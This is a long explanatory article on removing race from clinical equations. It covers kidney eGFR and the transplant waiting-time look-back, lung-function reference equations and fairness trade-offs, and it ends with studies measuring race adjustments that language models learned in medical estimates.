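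Hoenig and the students took their findings to the head of the clinical laboratory, the chief of medicine, the kidney specialists and several committees. Some colleagues were surprised to learn that eGFR was only an estimate. Martha Pavlakis, who directed the transplant institute, and her team began using the lower of the two results for every patient on 1 January 2017, without waiting for new software. The laboratory dropped its racial labels the same year and reported the two numbers as a range, with a short explanation.

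In a second article, from December, Titus (2021) describes Hoenig and Pavlakis's later assessment of the results. Before the change, 26% of Black patients had joined the transplant list before starting dialysis, compared with 70% of white patients. The share of Black patients doing so rose steadily afterwards. Nine patients qualified who would not have with the coefficient, and they gained an average of 476 days of waiting time. The assessment covered one hospital and had no comparison group, and its results came out in October 2021, too late to influence the national decision.

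### Other hospitals follow

At the University of Washington, students' questions led to a working group, and after two years the university dropped race from the equation on 1 June 2020. Geoffrey Baird, who ran its laboratory department, told Titus that his group had doubts about the original studies, how people assigned race, and fairness. The laboratory was already replacing the MDRD equation with the 2009 one, so a further change took little extra work. Vanderbilt University removed race that summer. Karampreet Kaur, a student there, had spent nearly two years on the campaign and had consulted the Harvard students. Several hospitals had now reached the same conclusion, but they had partly learned from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate reviews would have been.

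The laboratory at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital kept both results but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told Titus that a very small group had lobbied the laboratory without others knowing, and that the new labels "stereotyped ethnic groups even more". The hospital had removed the word "race" but kept the muscle-mass explanation, which was the less well-supported part of the old practice.

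Software made the coefficient hard to notice. Hoenig told Titus that some record systems took a patient's race from the registration desk and applied the multiplier without telling the doctor. Some doctors believed their hospital did not use race when it did.

Many laboratories also wanted a single national standard. Lesley Inker, a kidney specialist at Tufts who had worked on the equations, said her colleagues opposed quick unilateral changes. Their worry was reasonable, because if hospitals changed separately, a patient's diagnosis could depend on which one had tested the blood. It also meant that the laboratories that waited would not change until a national body did.

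### The summer of 2020

In 2020 Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein (one of the three students from Hoenig's class) and David Jones published *Hidden in Plain Sight* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They examined more than a dozen medical formulas that used race, in kidney care, heart surgery, childbirth and elsewhere, and argued that these could steer care away from Black patients. The article's contribution was to present the kidney coefficient as one case of a general habit, in a journal that most American doctors know, rather than to report new measurements of kidney function. The chairman of a US House committee then asked medical associations for guidance to correct the misuse of race in such formulas, according to AAMC.

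In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force to review the existing formula, which they still described as reliable and accurate. Experts had criticized its race coefficient for years, but resistance among kidney specialists was considerable. Some of them "have a hard time letting the race modifier go", the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya told MDedge, a medical news site. Levey and others who had built the equations warned that removing the coefficient could make estimates for Black patients too low. Tod Ibrahim, the nephrology society's executive vice president, told AAMC that the discussion had been going on for quite some time, but that the pandemic and the country's willingness to confront systemic racism had made it urgent.

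### The task force

The task force worked for ten months. According to Titus, it held more than 40 sessions, heard 97 experts and took testimony from about 450 students, clinicians, patients and others. It began with 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five. Twelve of the 26 did not use race, but researchers had developed seven of those in populations with no Black people. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022) lists the six criteria the task force applied: whether laboratories could run the test, how easily they could adopt the equation, the diversity of its source data, its agreement with measured GFR, its consequences for care and research, and how well it served patients.

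In early March 2021, before the task force had finished, the societies' presidents stated jointly that eGFR equations should not use race. The task force's interim report appeared in April without a recommendation, and Baird called it "more of a plan to eventually say something". By August, the only open question was which race-free approach to use, and a statement by the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology (2021) described the task force's charge as finding one.

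The final report, released on 23 September 2021, recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt the race-free creatinine equation that CKD-EPI published the same day. It also called for research on new markers and wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm doubtful results. Only about 2% of laboratories ran cystatin C tests in-house, which helps explain why creatinine remained the standard test despite its known weakness.

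Inker and Powe belonged both to the task force, which Powe co-chaired, and to the group that developed the new equation. This made coordination easier but meant that the people choosing the replacement were not fully independent of those who developed it. The National Kidney Foundation updated its online calculators at the same time, and the College of American Pathologists endorsed the new equations. The replacement passed into guidelines, laboratories and calculators within weeks, at least formally, whereas the old coefficient had taken years to get there from a journal.

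### New data or social pressure?

New data seem to have had little to do with the decision to remove race. CKD-EPI built the race-free creatinine equation from the same data as its 2009 equation, so it could have produced a race-free version then. Its 2012 cystatin C equation already omitted race. In tests published in 2021, the race-free creatinine equation had a smaller gap than the old one between Black patients and others in the share of estimates close to measured GFR, but a larger gap in bias. A committee choosing between the two creatinine equations on accuracy alone could have defended either.

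Obayemi and colleagues recall that some people saw removing race as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable lacked scientific merit. By its own account, the task force considered more than accuracy. Cynthia Delgado, its other co-chair, said in the societies' announcement, *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021), that the approach had "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". The same announcement credits medical students and other trainees with leading the call to action.

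Data mattered more to the choice of replacement. Many hospitals had dropped only the race coefficient, and CKD-EPI's test showed that this made estimates for Black patients considerably too low. Greg Miller, a task force member, pointed out that these hospitals were not following the recommendation, because the new equation changes all the coefficients. Powe said medicine had needed "a pathway to replacement", and without an alternative that laboratories could program immediately, the societies might have delayed further.

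Pressure and evidence also worked together. Anyone who read the 1999 study closely could have seen its weaknesses, such as its small Black sample and its poor references on muscle. Students who objected to the use of race had a motive to read it that closely, which most specialists lacked. Social pressure looks like the main cause of both the decision and its timing, but it could also have produced a worse rule, as it did for a time in San Francisco.

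### The transplant look-back

The task force could only recommend a change, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list for organs, could require one. From 27 July 2022 it prohibited transplant programmes from using any eGFR formula that included race. This helped future candidates but did not change the position of those already assessed with the old formula. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that the network's board voted unanimously on 5 December 2022 to correct past cases too. The review of those cases took effect on 5 January 2023.

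Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to complete the steps in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. They had to tell every kidney candidate, of any race, about the policy. They then had to check the records of everyone registered as Black or African American, send OPTN proof for each person who qualified, tell candidates the result and certify that they had finished. Hospitals must still do this for new candidates.

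Candidates needed an old laboratory result as proof. According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, the result had to show an eGFR above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it. The transplant network then moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that result.

This window is narrow for the 60-year-old man in the earlier examples. He needs a dated blood test with a creatinine between 3.18 and 3.59, his two thresholds under the 2009 equation. At 3.0 he did not qualify under either version, and at 3.8 he qualified under both. If his kidneys failed quickly, he may have passed through the range between two appointments.

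Patients with the necessary records could gain years of waiting time under the rule, and one gained 21 years. The look-back counts from the blood test, as if the patient had registered that day. Other candidates who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time when they register, even if their eGFR fell below 20 earlier.

Many other candidates gained nothing. Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network's list included 274 Black candidates. Staff searched the hospital's records for each person's oldest qualifying result. They obtained credit for 109 people (40%), with a median gain of 1.7 years and a mean of 2.7. They found no qualifying result for 104 others, and nobody knows how many of those had ever met the test. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Obayemi and colleagues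 call all 274 "eligible", meaning only that they were Black candidates on the list.

Some patients without credit probably had no earlier blood tests because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Others had been tested at a clinic, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory whose records the transplant hospital could not access. At Northwestern, 53% of those without credit had only or mainly results from their time on dialysis, compared with 33% of those with credit. Those results usually come too late to show when eGFR first crossed 20.

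Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, studied the first year of the look-back nationally. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit and that the share varied between hospitals. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care also had better records, in which case the look-back would have favoured patients who were already better served. Northwestern's data do not confirm this. Insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation were similar in patients with and without credit, although the sample of 274 people was too small to rule out a modest difference.

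*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes the network's proposal to improve its own policy, which went to its board in June 2025. Hospitals would have to write down which sources they search, how they confirm a candidate's race and how they notify patients. The committee declined to prescribe a list of sources because hospitals' resources and record systems differ. Although the network had banned race from the formula, hospitals still need to confirm it to find the people the old formula affected, since only candidates recorded as Black can receive credit.

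### Did the look-back work?

Khazanchi, Fleishman, Eneanya and colleagues published the main evaluation in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), it covered 181,314 kidney candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credit. The median gain was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years, which makes the mean about 2.4. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), 7,484 of these people received a kidney during the study, and fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit. That share includes candidates who never qualified, so it does not measure how many eligible people the hospitals missed.

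The researchers estimated the policy's effect on transplants by comparing trends before and after January 2023. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Among everyone else, the change was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* discusses why the gains stalled and quotes the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella, who says the policy has now repaid a historical debt. The parallel decline among other candidates also suggests that something besides the policy was lowering both rates.

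HCPLive reports that transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, but transplants from living donors did not. This also supports the view that the waiting-time credits caused the increase, because waiting time affects who gets a deceased donor's kidney, while a living donor usually chooses the recipient.

It is less clear that the gains left other patients no worse off. Ebony Boulware, in a commentary on the evaluation, wrote that better care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". But waiting lists work by relative priority, so moving one person up delays someone else unless more kidneys become available. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows that total kidney transplants rose by 11% between the two years before July 2022 and the two years after, with increases of 18% among Black patients and 4% among white patients.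 This growth in supply made the change easier to absorb, but some non-Black patients probably still waited longer than they otherwise would have. Whether that is unfair depends on whether their earlier place in the queue was fair.

Li's report also covers the July 2022 ban. The share of Black candidates who joined the list before dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%, and the share of Black recipients who got a transplant before dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%. These changes fit the ban's aim, but the period overlaps with the look-back. The chance of getting a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points among both Black and Asian candidates, although neither rule was meant to help Asian candidates.

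Several people who worked for the change also evaluated it. According to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, Pavlakis stopped using the coefficient for transplants in 2017, chaired the network's kidney committee during the look-back, and is the evaluation's senior author. Eneanya had served on the task force. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the figures, and Schold's separate study also linked credit to a higher rate of deceased-donor transplants.

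### How far the revision has gone

By late 2026 the race-free equation was normal in the United States but not universal. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a November brief from the health policy organization KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. The transplant rule binds every kidney programme, but ordinary laboratories have more freedom. AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* says the health service for military veterans planned to convert all its laboratories by April 2022, and most reported doing so. American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change* tells patients that most American laboratories, hospitals and doctors' offices have switched, but advises them to check. Some laboratories have been slow to switch before, and were still using the MDRD equation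 in 2021, twelve years after its successor appeared.

Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues explain that drug manufacturers long based their dosing advice for patients with weak kidneys on the old Cockcroft–Gault formula. That formula never included race, but it can give a different result from the eGFR on the same patient's laboratory report. A coalition that includes the National Kidney Foundation now urges doctors to use the 2021 equation for doses too, with an adjustment for body size.

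In 2024, the international guideline body KDIGO advised against using race. European laboratories had less reason to adopt the American replacement, because the 2009 equation without its race coefficient already suited their mostly non-Black patients. The coefficient had also fitted Black Europeans poorly. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues cite a study in which Black Europeans' creatinine was only 8% higher than white patients' at similar measured GFR, about half the difference the coefficient assumed. Europe also has its own equation, from the European Kidney Function Consortium, which *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* compares with the American ones. According to that article, the 2021 Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide estimate of illness, still used the 2009 equation as its reference.

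Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent European comparison in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*. They applied the 2009 equation, with its race coefficient, and the 2021 equation to 21,617 adults in the HELIUS study, which covers Amsterdam's main ethnic groups. The table compares the results.

| Participants | Mean eGFR, 2009 | Mean eGFR, 2021 | eGFR below 60, 2009 | eGFR below 60, 2021 |
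|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Surinamese, 4,151 | 103 | 92 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Ghanaian, 2,339 | 104 | 93 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan, 15,127 | 102 | 104 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Despite these shifts, the two equations agreed on who had kidney disease in about 99% of cases. The choice of equation also made almost no difference to results from SCORE2, a European calculator of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. With kidney disease included, the median risk was 0.68% in Ghanaian participants and 1.26% in African Surinamese participants under both equations. Huisman and colleagues concluded that doctors can use the equations interchangeably.

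That conclusion is too broad. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, points out that participants were 44 years old on average and that few had an eGFR near 60, where a ten-point change could alter a diagnosis. Most of those classified as having kidney disease qualified because of protein in their urine, which neither equation affects. The published counts are also inconsistent. In the largest group, 1,565 people had enough protein in their urine for the diagnosis, but only 1,526 are listed as having the disease under the 2021 equation. HELIUS is reassuring about heart-risk scores in fairly young, healthy adults, but it cannot show which equation is more accurate for Black Europeans because nobody measured the participants' GFR.

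## Did the same correction suit every equation?

Many clinical equations besides the kidney equation have adjusted for race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Lung testing is the most useful comparison because race adjustment there could either harm or protect Black people. In clinics, it made Black patients' lungs look healthier than a single standard for all races would have, which could delay treatment. Regulators required it in cotton mills so that employers would not treat healthy Black workers as unfit.

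### How doctors read a lung test

In spirometry, a person takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine that records the total volume of air (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume in the first second (FEV1). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests blocked airways, as in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the volumes are low but the ratio is normal, the lungs may be small or stiff.

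Taller people have bigger lungs, so a measured lung volume means little by itself. Doctors compare it with the volume that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and sometimes race. They express the comparison as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the healthy reference group, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it.

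An eGFR estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, which hospital staff can also measure, so researchers found the kidney equation's errors by comparing the two. Nobody can check a lung reference equation this way in someone who is ill, because it predicts how well that person's lungs would work if they were healthy.

Black people's lung volumes average 12 to 15% lower than those of White people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill, who had studied Black and White asbestos workers, proposed a correction factor of 1.132. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe it as a multiplier for White reference values, but multiplying would raise the standard for Black patients. Lowering it requires dividing by 1.132, or multiplying by about 0.88. Rossiter and Weill attributed the gap to differences in body build, so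 the correction treated it as normal and harmless. Differences in creatinine were treated as normal for a similarly plausible reason, muscle mass.

Gaffney, Woolhandler and Himmelstein illustrate the effect with two men, one Black and one White, who each blow out 3.5 litres in the first second. With race-specific equations, this is 91% of the predicted value for the Black man and 78% for the White man. Doctors often treat 80% as the bottom of the normal range, so only the White man's result looks abnormal.

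The correction was slow to become standard. In a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, 53% made no ethnic correction. Most of the others used a fixed factor between 1.10 and 1.15. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society began recommending race-specific equations in 2005, three years after the kidney guideline that named the MDRD equation.

### A correction meant to protect workers

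Histories of the spirometer usually begin with Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery 19th-century physician who claimed that Black people's lungs had a 20% "deficiency". Adibi and Sadatsafavi accept this history but object to treating every later correction as a continuation of it. Their main counterexample is a rule from 1978.

That year the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, issued a standard for cotton dust, which can cause a lung disease called byssinosis. Employers had to test exposed workers' breathing. The version in force in 2014, OSHA's *Cotton dust*, multiplies the predicted values for Black workers by 0.85 "to adjust for ethnic differences". It gives no other reason, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the aim was to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants. The rule covers new employees before their first assignment,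 not applicants, but a poor result could still hurt these employees because the examining doctor had to recommend any limits on their exposure to dust.

In *Comparison of Spirometric Reference Values for Caucasian and African American Blue-Collar Workers*, Hankinson, Kinsley and Wagner (1996) used spirometry tests of 1,399 workers with no documented exposure to lung hazards at work, from 14 plants in North Carolina. They set the lower limit of normal from White non-smokers without symptoms. Without a correction, 37.4% of Black workers and 10.2% of White workers fell below that limit. With the 15% correction, 11.5% of Black workers did.

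An employer who applied the White standard to everyone would therefore have marked more than a third of these Black workers as abnormal. The Black workers did not seem sicker, though. Black men reported less coughing, phlegm and wheezing than White men, and leaving out everyone with symptoms hardly changed the results. This is good evidence that an uncorrected standard would have been unfair in hiring, although early lung damage does not always cause symptoms.

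Hankinson and colleagues warned that, with a single correction factor, shorter Black workers might test as normal when their work was harming them. The average gap in their data was nearer 13% than 15%, and race accounted for only about 4% of the variation in FEV1. They suggested relying more on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which differed little between the groups, and on repeated tests of the same worker.

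A worker who is already ill has the opposite interest from a job applicant, because the correction makes lost lung function look smaller and can reduce compensation. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes a 2025 article by Khazanchi and three co-authors, who called for remedies for people whose disability ratings or payments the equations may have lowered. The cotton-dust rule still uses race. WorkCare's *OSHA Updates Cotton Dust Standard* (2019) reports that the revised rule requires reference values from a national health survey, and these are also race-specific.

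### From race-specific to race-averaged equations

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published the GLI-2012 equations, which had separate predictions for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. Everyone else got an average of the four.

Ten years later the group used the same data to produce GLI-Global, a single set of equations for everyone. It weighted the observations so that each of the four groups counted equally, regardless of its size in the data. The American and European societies now recommend only GLI-Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that "race neutral" describes how doctors choose the equation, since they no longer ask about race. The equation itself is a composite of the race-specific ones.

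The race-neutral lung function equations still rely on the racial categories used in the earlier race-specific ones. At some study sites, investigators gave every participant the same racial label. The African American data came only from the United States, and the investigators later called the Northeast Asian category outdated. Critics see no evidence for giving the four groups equal weight, while the equations' developers say the weights have little effect.

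### What does leaving race out assume?

Lower average lung function in Black Americans could reflect harmless differences in build, or damage from polluted air, dangerous jobs and poverty. Doctors using a race-specific standard would mistake any such damage for normal lung function, but if the difference is harmless, doctors using a White standard would find disease in healthy people. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that GLI-Global, which is reputed to be neutral between these explanations, relies on an implicit assumption about them, and they calculate that assumption.

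They start by splitting each person's lung function into two parts:

LF = LF* − D

LF is the measured value, LF* is what the person would have reached without harmful exposures, and D is the loss caused by those exposures. The gap Δ between two groups is the difference in their average LF. The share of this gap that comes from exposures is then:

φ = (average D in the Black group − average D in the White group) ÷ Δ

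If φ is 1, unequal exposures explain the whole gap, and the White standard is right for everyone. If φ is 0, they explain none of it, and separate standards are right. Nobody can observe LF* or D directly, but any single standard can be translated into the value of φ for which it would be correct:

implied φ = (GLI-Global prediction − GLI-2012 Black prediction) ÷ (GLI-2012 White prediction − GLI-2012 Black prediction)

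The formula gives how far the new equation has moved from the old Black standard towards the old White one, as a fraction of the gap between them. Suppose that for people of a certain age, sex and height the old equations predicted 4.00 litres for a White person and 3.40 for a Black person, and the new equation predicts 3.77 for both. The new value is 0.37 litres above the old Black value, and the gap is 0.60 litres, so the implied φ is about 0.62. A Black patient in this group who blows 3.10 litres drops from 91% of the predicted value to 82%.

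These volumes are invented, but 62% is the actual result for Black adults. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated it from the FEV1 of 9,878 adults in an American health survey from 2007 to 2012. Using GLI-Global therefore amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the Black–White gap. For Asian adults the figure was 39%. These percentages result from the decision to average four groups equally, not from evidence about pollution or poverty, and a different set of groups or weights would have produced different ones.

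For comparison, Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite an estimate that social conditions explain 26.3% of the gap between Black and White Americans and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and White Americans. By this measure, GLI-Global overcorrects. But the estimate comes from their own earlier work on the same national survey, and a survey of adults probably misses much of what affected the participants' lungs in childhood, so the true share could well be higher than 26%. The finding that any single standard implies some value of φ does not depend on this estimate.

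The race-free kidney equation involves a similar hidden choice, because the proportion of Black participants in its data determined how its error was divided between groups. When a formula leaves out race, doctors no longer have to enter it, but someone has still decided how to treat the difference between the groups.

### Who is affected by the change?

Among Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test, researchers project that about 12.5 million may move into or out of a category of impaired breathing under GLI-Global. The table shows the projected net changes for Black and White people.

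| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating, workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting, workers exposed to dust or fumes | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
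| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting row includes many people who would never apply for such a job, so it overstates the practical effect. But it shows that the same change in the equation can help Black veterans claim compensation and keep other Black adults out of jobs. The effects are mixed within medicine too. An abnormal result can lead to earlier treatment, but Bonner and colleagues found that surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient. This may spare some patients dangerous surgery, but it may also deny others a cure.

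It is much harder to establish whether the new diagnoses are correct. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found nearly 40% more Black people with restricted lungs under GLI-Global, and suggests that the old equations had obscured real impairments. That conclusion is sound only if the new standard is the right one.

Researchers have tested which equation better predicts symptoms, hospital visits and deaths. In one large comparison, the two performed about equally well across 11 such outcomes. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found that race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on CT scans.

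Adibi and Sadatsafavi show why such tests can mislead. They added a deliberately bad equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. They compared how well the three equations' scores separated people who died within ten years from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.604 for GLI-2012, 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.787 for the bad equation. The bad equation probably did best because FEV1 falls with age and old people die sooner. Similarly, a score that carries information about race may predict deaths that have little to do with the lungs.

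### Two kinds of fairness

Two definitions from research on algorithmic fairness help explain the disagreement. A score meets *independence* if its distribution is the same in every group, so the same share of each group falls below the limit, for instance. It meets *sufficiency* if a given score implies the same risk in every group. Unlike race-averaged lung scores, race-specific ones roughly meet independence, because they compare each person with the average for their own group.

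These two reasonable-sounding criteria conflict when the groups' overall risks differ. Suppose a clinic serves two groups of 100 people. Group A has 80 people with large lungs and 20 with small lungs, and group B has 50 of each. In both groups, 10% of people with large lungs and 30% of people with small lungs become seriously ill. The clinic could flag everyone with small lungs, or it could adjust its standard to flag 20 people in each group.

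| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One standard: people flagged | 20 | 50 |
| One standard: illness among those flagged | 30% | 30% |
| One standard: illness among those passed | 10% | 10% |
| Adjusted standard: people flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Adjusted standard: illness among those flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Adjusted standard: illness among those passed | 10% | 17.5% |

With one standard, a result means the same thing in both groups, but the clinic flags far more people in group B. With the adjusted standard, the clinic flags equal numbers in each group, but to do so it must pass 30 people in group B who have small lungs. Nine of them will become ill, along with five of the 50 people in group B who have large lungs. A normal result is now less reassuring for group B, because 14 of the 80 people who receive one will become ill.

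The two groups have different overall rates of illness, 14% and 20%, so no score can have both the same distribution in each group and the same risk at each value. A group's overall rate is the sum, across all scores, of the share of people with each score multiplied by the risk at that score. If the shares and risks were the same in both groups, the overall rates would be too.

An adjusted standard could therefore satisfy both criteria if group B's smaller lungs were harmless and the two groups fell ill equally often. Several studies suggest that smaller lungs are not harmless. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that Black and White Americans with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. Gaffney and colleagues later repeated the analysis in a national health survey and found that the higher death rate of Black participants disappeared after accounting for FVC. These results suggest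 that race-averaged scores satisfy sufficiency and race-specific scores do not.

These findings are not conclusive, since Black Americans also die earlier for reasons unrelated to their lungs. If their smaller lungs were partly harmless, extra deaths from other causes could still make the risks look equal. Still, for a doctor deciding whom to treat, a score that means the same for every patient is a sensible aim, and race-averaged equations seem to come closer to it.

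Hiring is different because an employer who uses a lung test to screen applicants will reject more Black people under a race-averaged standard, even if the job does not require large lungs. The case for independence, meaning equal pass rates across racial groups, is stronger there. But a test meant to protect workers from dust has to detect damage in each worker, which equal pass rates do not ensure. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that the limits of all reference equations should lead doctors to re-examine decisions that depend on thresholds. For hiring, this could mean testing whether applicants can do the work.

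Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven medical society documents on race in clinical algorithms and found that none cited fairness research. A short calculation like the one above would have shown the societies that a change suited to clinics could exclude people from jobs.

### Calculators that dropped race and calculators that kept it

Other specialties have also removed race from their equations. Obstetricians took it out of the calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. In cardiology, doctors had used one set of equations for African American patients and another for everyone else since 2013. They used them to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke and to decide who should take a statin. Mensah describes how PREVENT, a set of equations without race, replaced those equations.

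PREVENT can include a score for the deprivation of a patient's neighbourhood, but patients may not welcome this substitute for race. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a medical calculator and only 47% with a postal code. For lung tests, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-averaged ones. By contrast, among the 66 lung specialists who answered the survey in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones. Only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all who did worked at academic centres, so the results may not reflect ordinary practice.

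Two professional bodies have refused to remove race from clinical equations. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept it in its surgical risk calculators, and the board of the International Osteoporosis Foundation defended the race-specific versions of FRAX, which estimates the risk of a broken bone. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, both concluded that removing race would reduce accuracy too much, and that the loss would unfairly affect underserved groups. Bone specialists disagree, however. The board was responding to a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, which had recommended revising the fracture calculators.

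The argument for keeping race is stronger here than it was for lungs. These calculators predict events, so researchers can check them within a few years by counting how many patients died or broke a bone. If a race-free version predicts that 2% of a group will die and 3% do, those patients consented to surgery after being told their risk was lower than it was. A lung reference equation defines what is normal, so adjusting it for race can make lungs damaged by bad air or dangerous work count as healthy. Adjusting a forecast does not label that damage normal, but it can still mislead if race stands in for something doctors could measure directly, such as poverty or another illness.

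The race coefficient in the kidney equation was somewhat too large for Black Americans and usually made estimates worse elsewhere, and cystatin C offered a way to do without it. These findings don't automatically apply to a fracture calculator or a breathing test for mill workers. "Race adjustment is always wrong" would also be a miscalibrated consensus, because it extends a finding from one equation to others that nobody has tested in the same way. A language model trained on the many articles about the kidney reform could learn that rule as easily as an earlier model could learn the coefficient.

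## Which race adjustments have language models learned?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 had learned to adjust both kidney and lung estimates for race. One raised its kidney estimates for Black patients by 23%, more than either of the old equations did. Researchers found these adjustments by asking chatbots medical questions and reading the answers, and by asking for thousands of estimates and working out the formula that best described them.

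### What chatbots answered in 2023

Omiye and colleagues ran an early test between May and August 2023. According to Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the team asked four commercial chatbots (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each. All four gave some debunked answers.

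All the models tested failed on questions about kidney function and lung capacity. In some runs, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a kidney formula that used race, even when the question did not mention race, and justified it by citing muscle mass. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question was about a Black man or woman.

Answers also varied between runs, so a doctor who asked once might have seen a race-free formula and concluded that the chatbot was up to date. Five runs can show that a bad answer is possible, but they are too few for a reliable estimate of how common it is.

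The chatbots did better on questions that were openly about race. When asked about the genetic basis of race, they nearly always called it a social category that does not match genetic differences, and none endorsed the false claim that White people have larger brains. However, all four described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. A chatbot could therefore explain in one conversation that race is not a biological category and recommend an equation in another that treated it as one.

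### Twenty thousand invented patients

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the adjustment instead of asking about it. They invented 20,000 patients, each with an age, sex, creatinine level and race (White or Black). They drew these values independently, so the Black and White patients were alike on average in age, sex and creatinine level.

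Next, they described each patient to three models in a separate request, for example as a 58-year-old White woman with a creatinine of 0.8. They asked for the eGFR to two decimal places, with no explanation. Finally, they fitted a regression with the same form as the CKD-EPI equation to the logarithms of the answers. This gives an implicit coefficient, which is the race multiplier that best fits a model's numbers, regardless of how the model answers direct questions about race.

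Levey's group used much the same technique on real patients in 1999, but their Black participants could have differed from the others in several ways. Here the prompts differed systematically by only one word, so that word must have caused the gap in the answers.

The table compares the fitted formulas with the two CKD-EPI equations.

| Term | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
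|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black race | 1.153 | 1.227 | 1.008 | 1.159 | none |
| Female sex | 1.187 | 1.054 | 1.056 | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| Each year of age | 0.9919 | 0.9934 | 0.9894 | 0.9929 | 0.9938 |
| Exponent for high creatinine | −1.054 | −1.085 | −1.355 | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| Starting constant | 156 | 137 | 178 | 141 | 142 |

GPT-4's race coefficient is almost the same as the 2009 equation's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is higher than even the MDRD equation's 1.212, and Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly adjusts for race.

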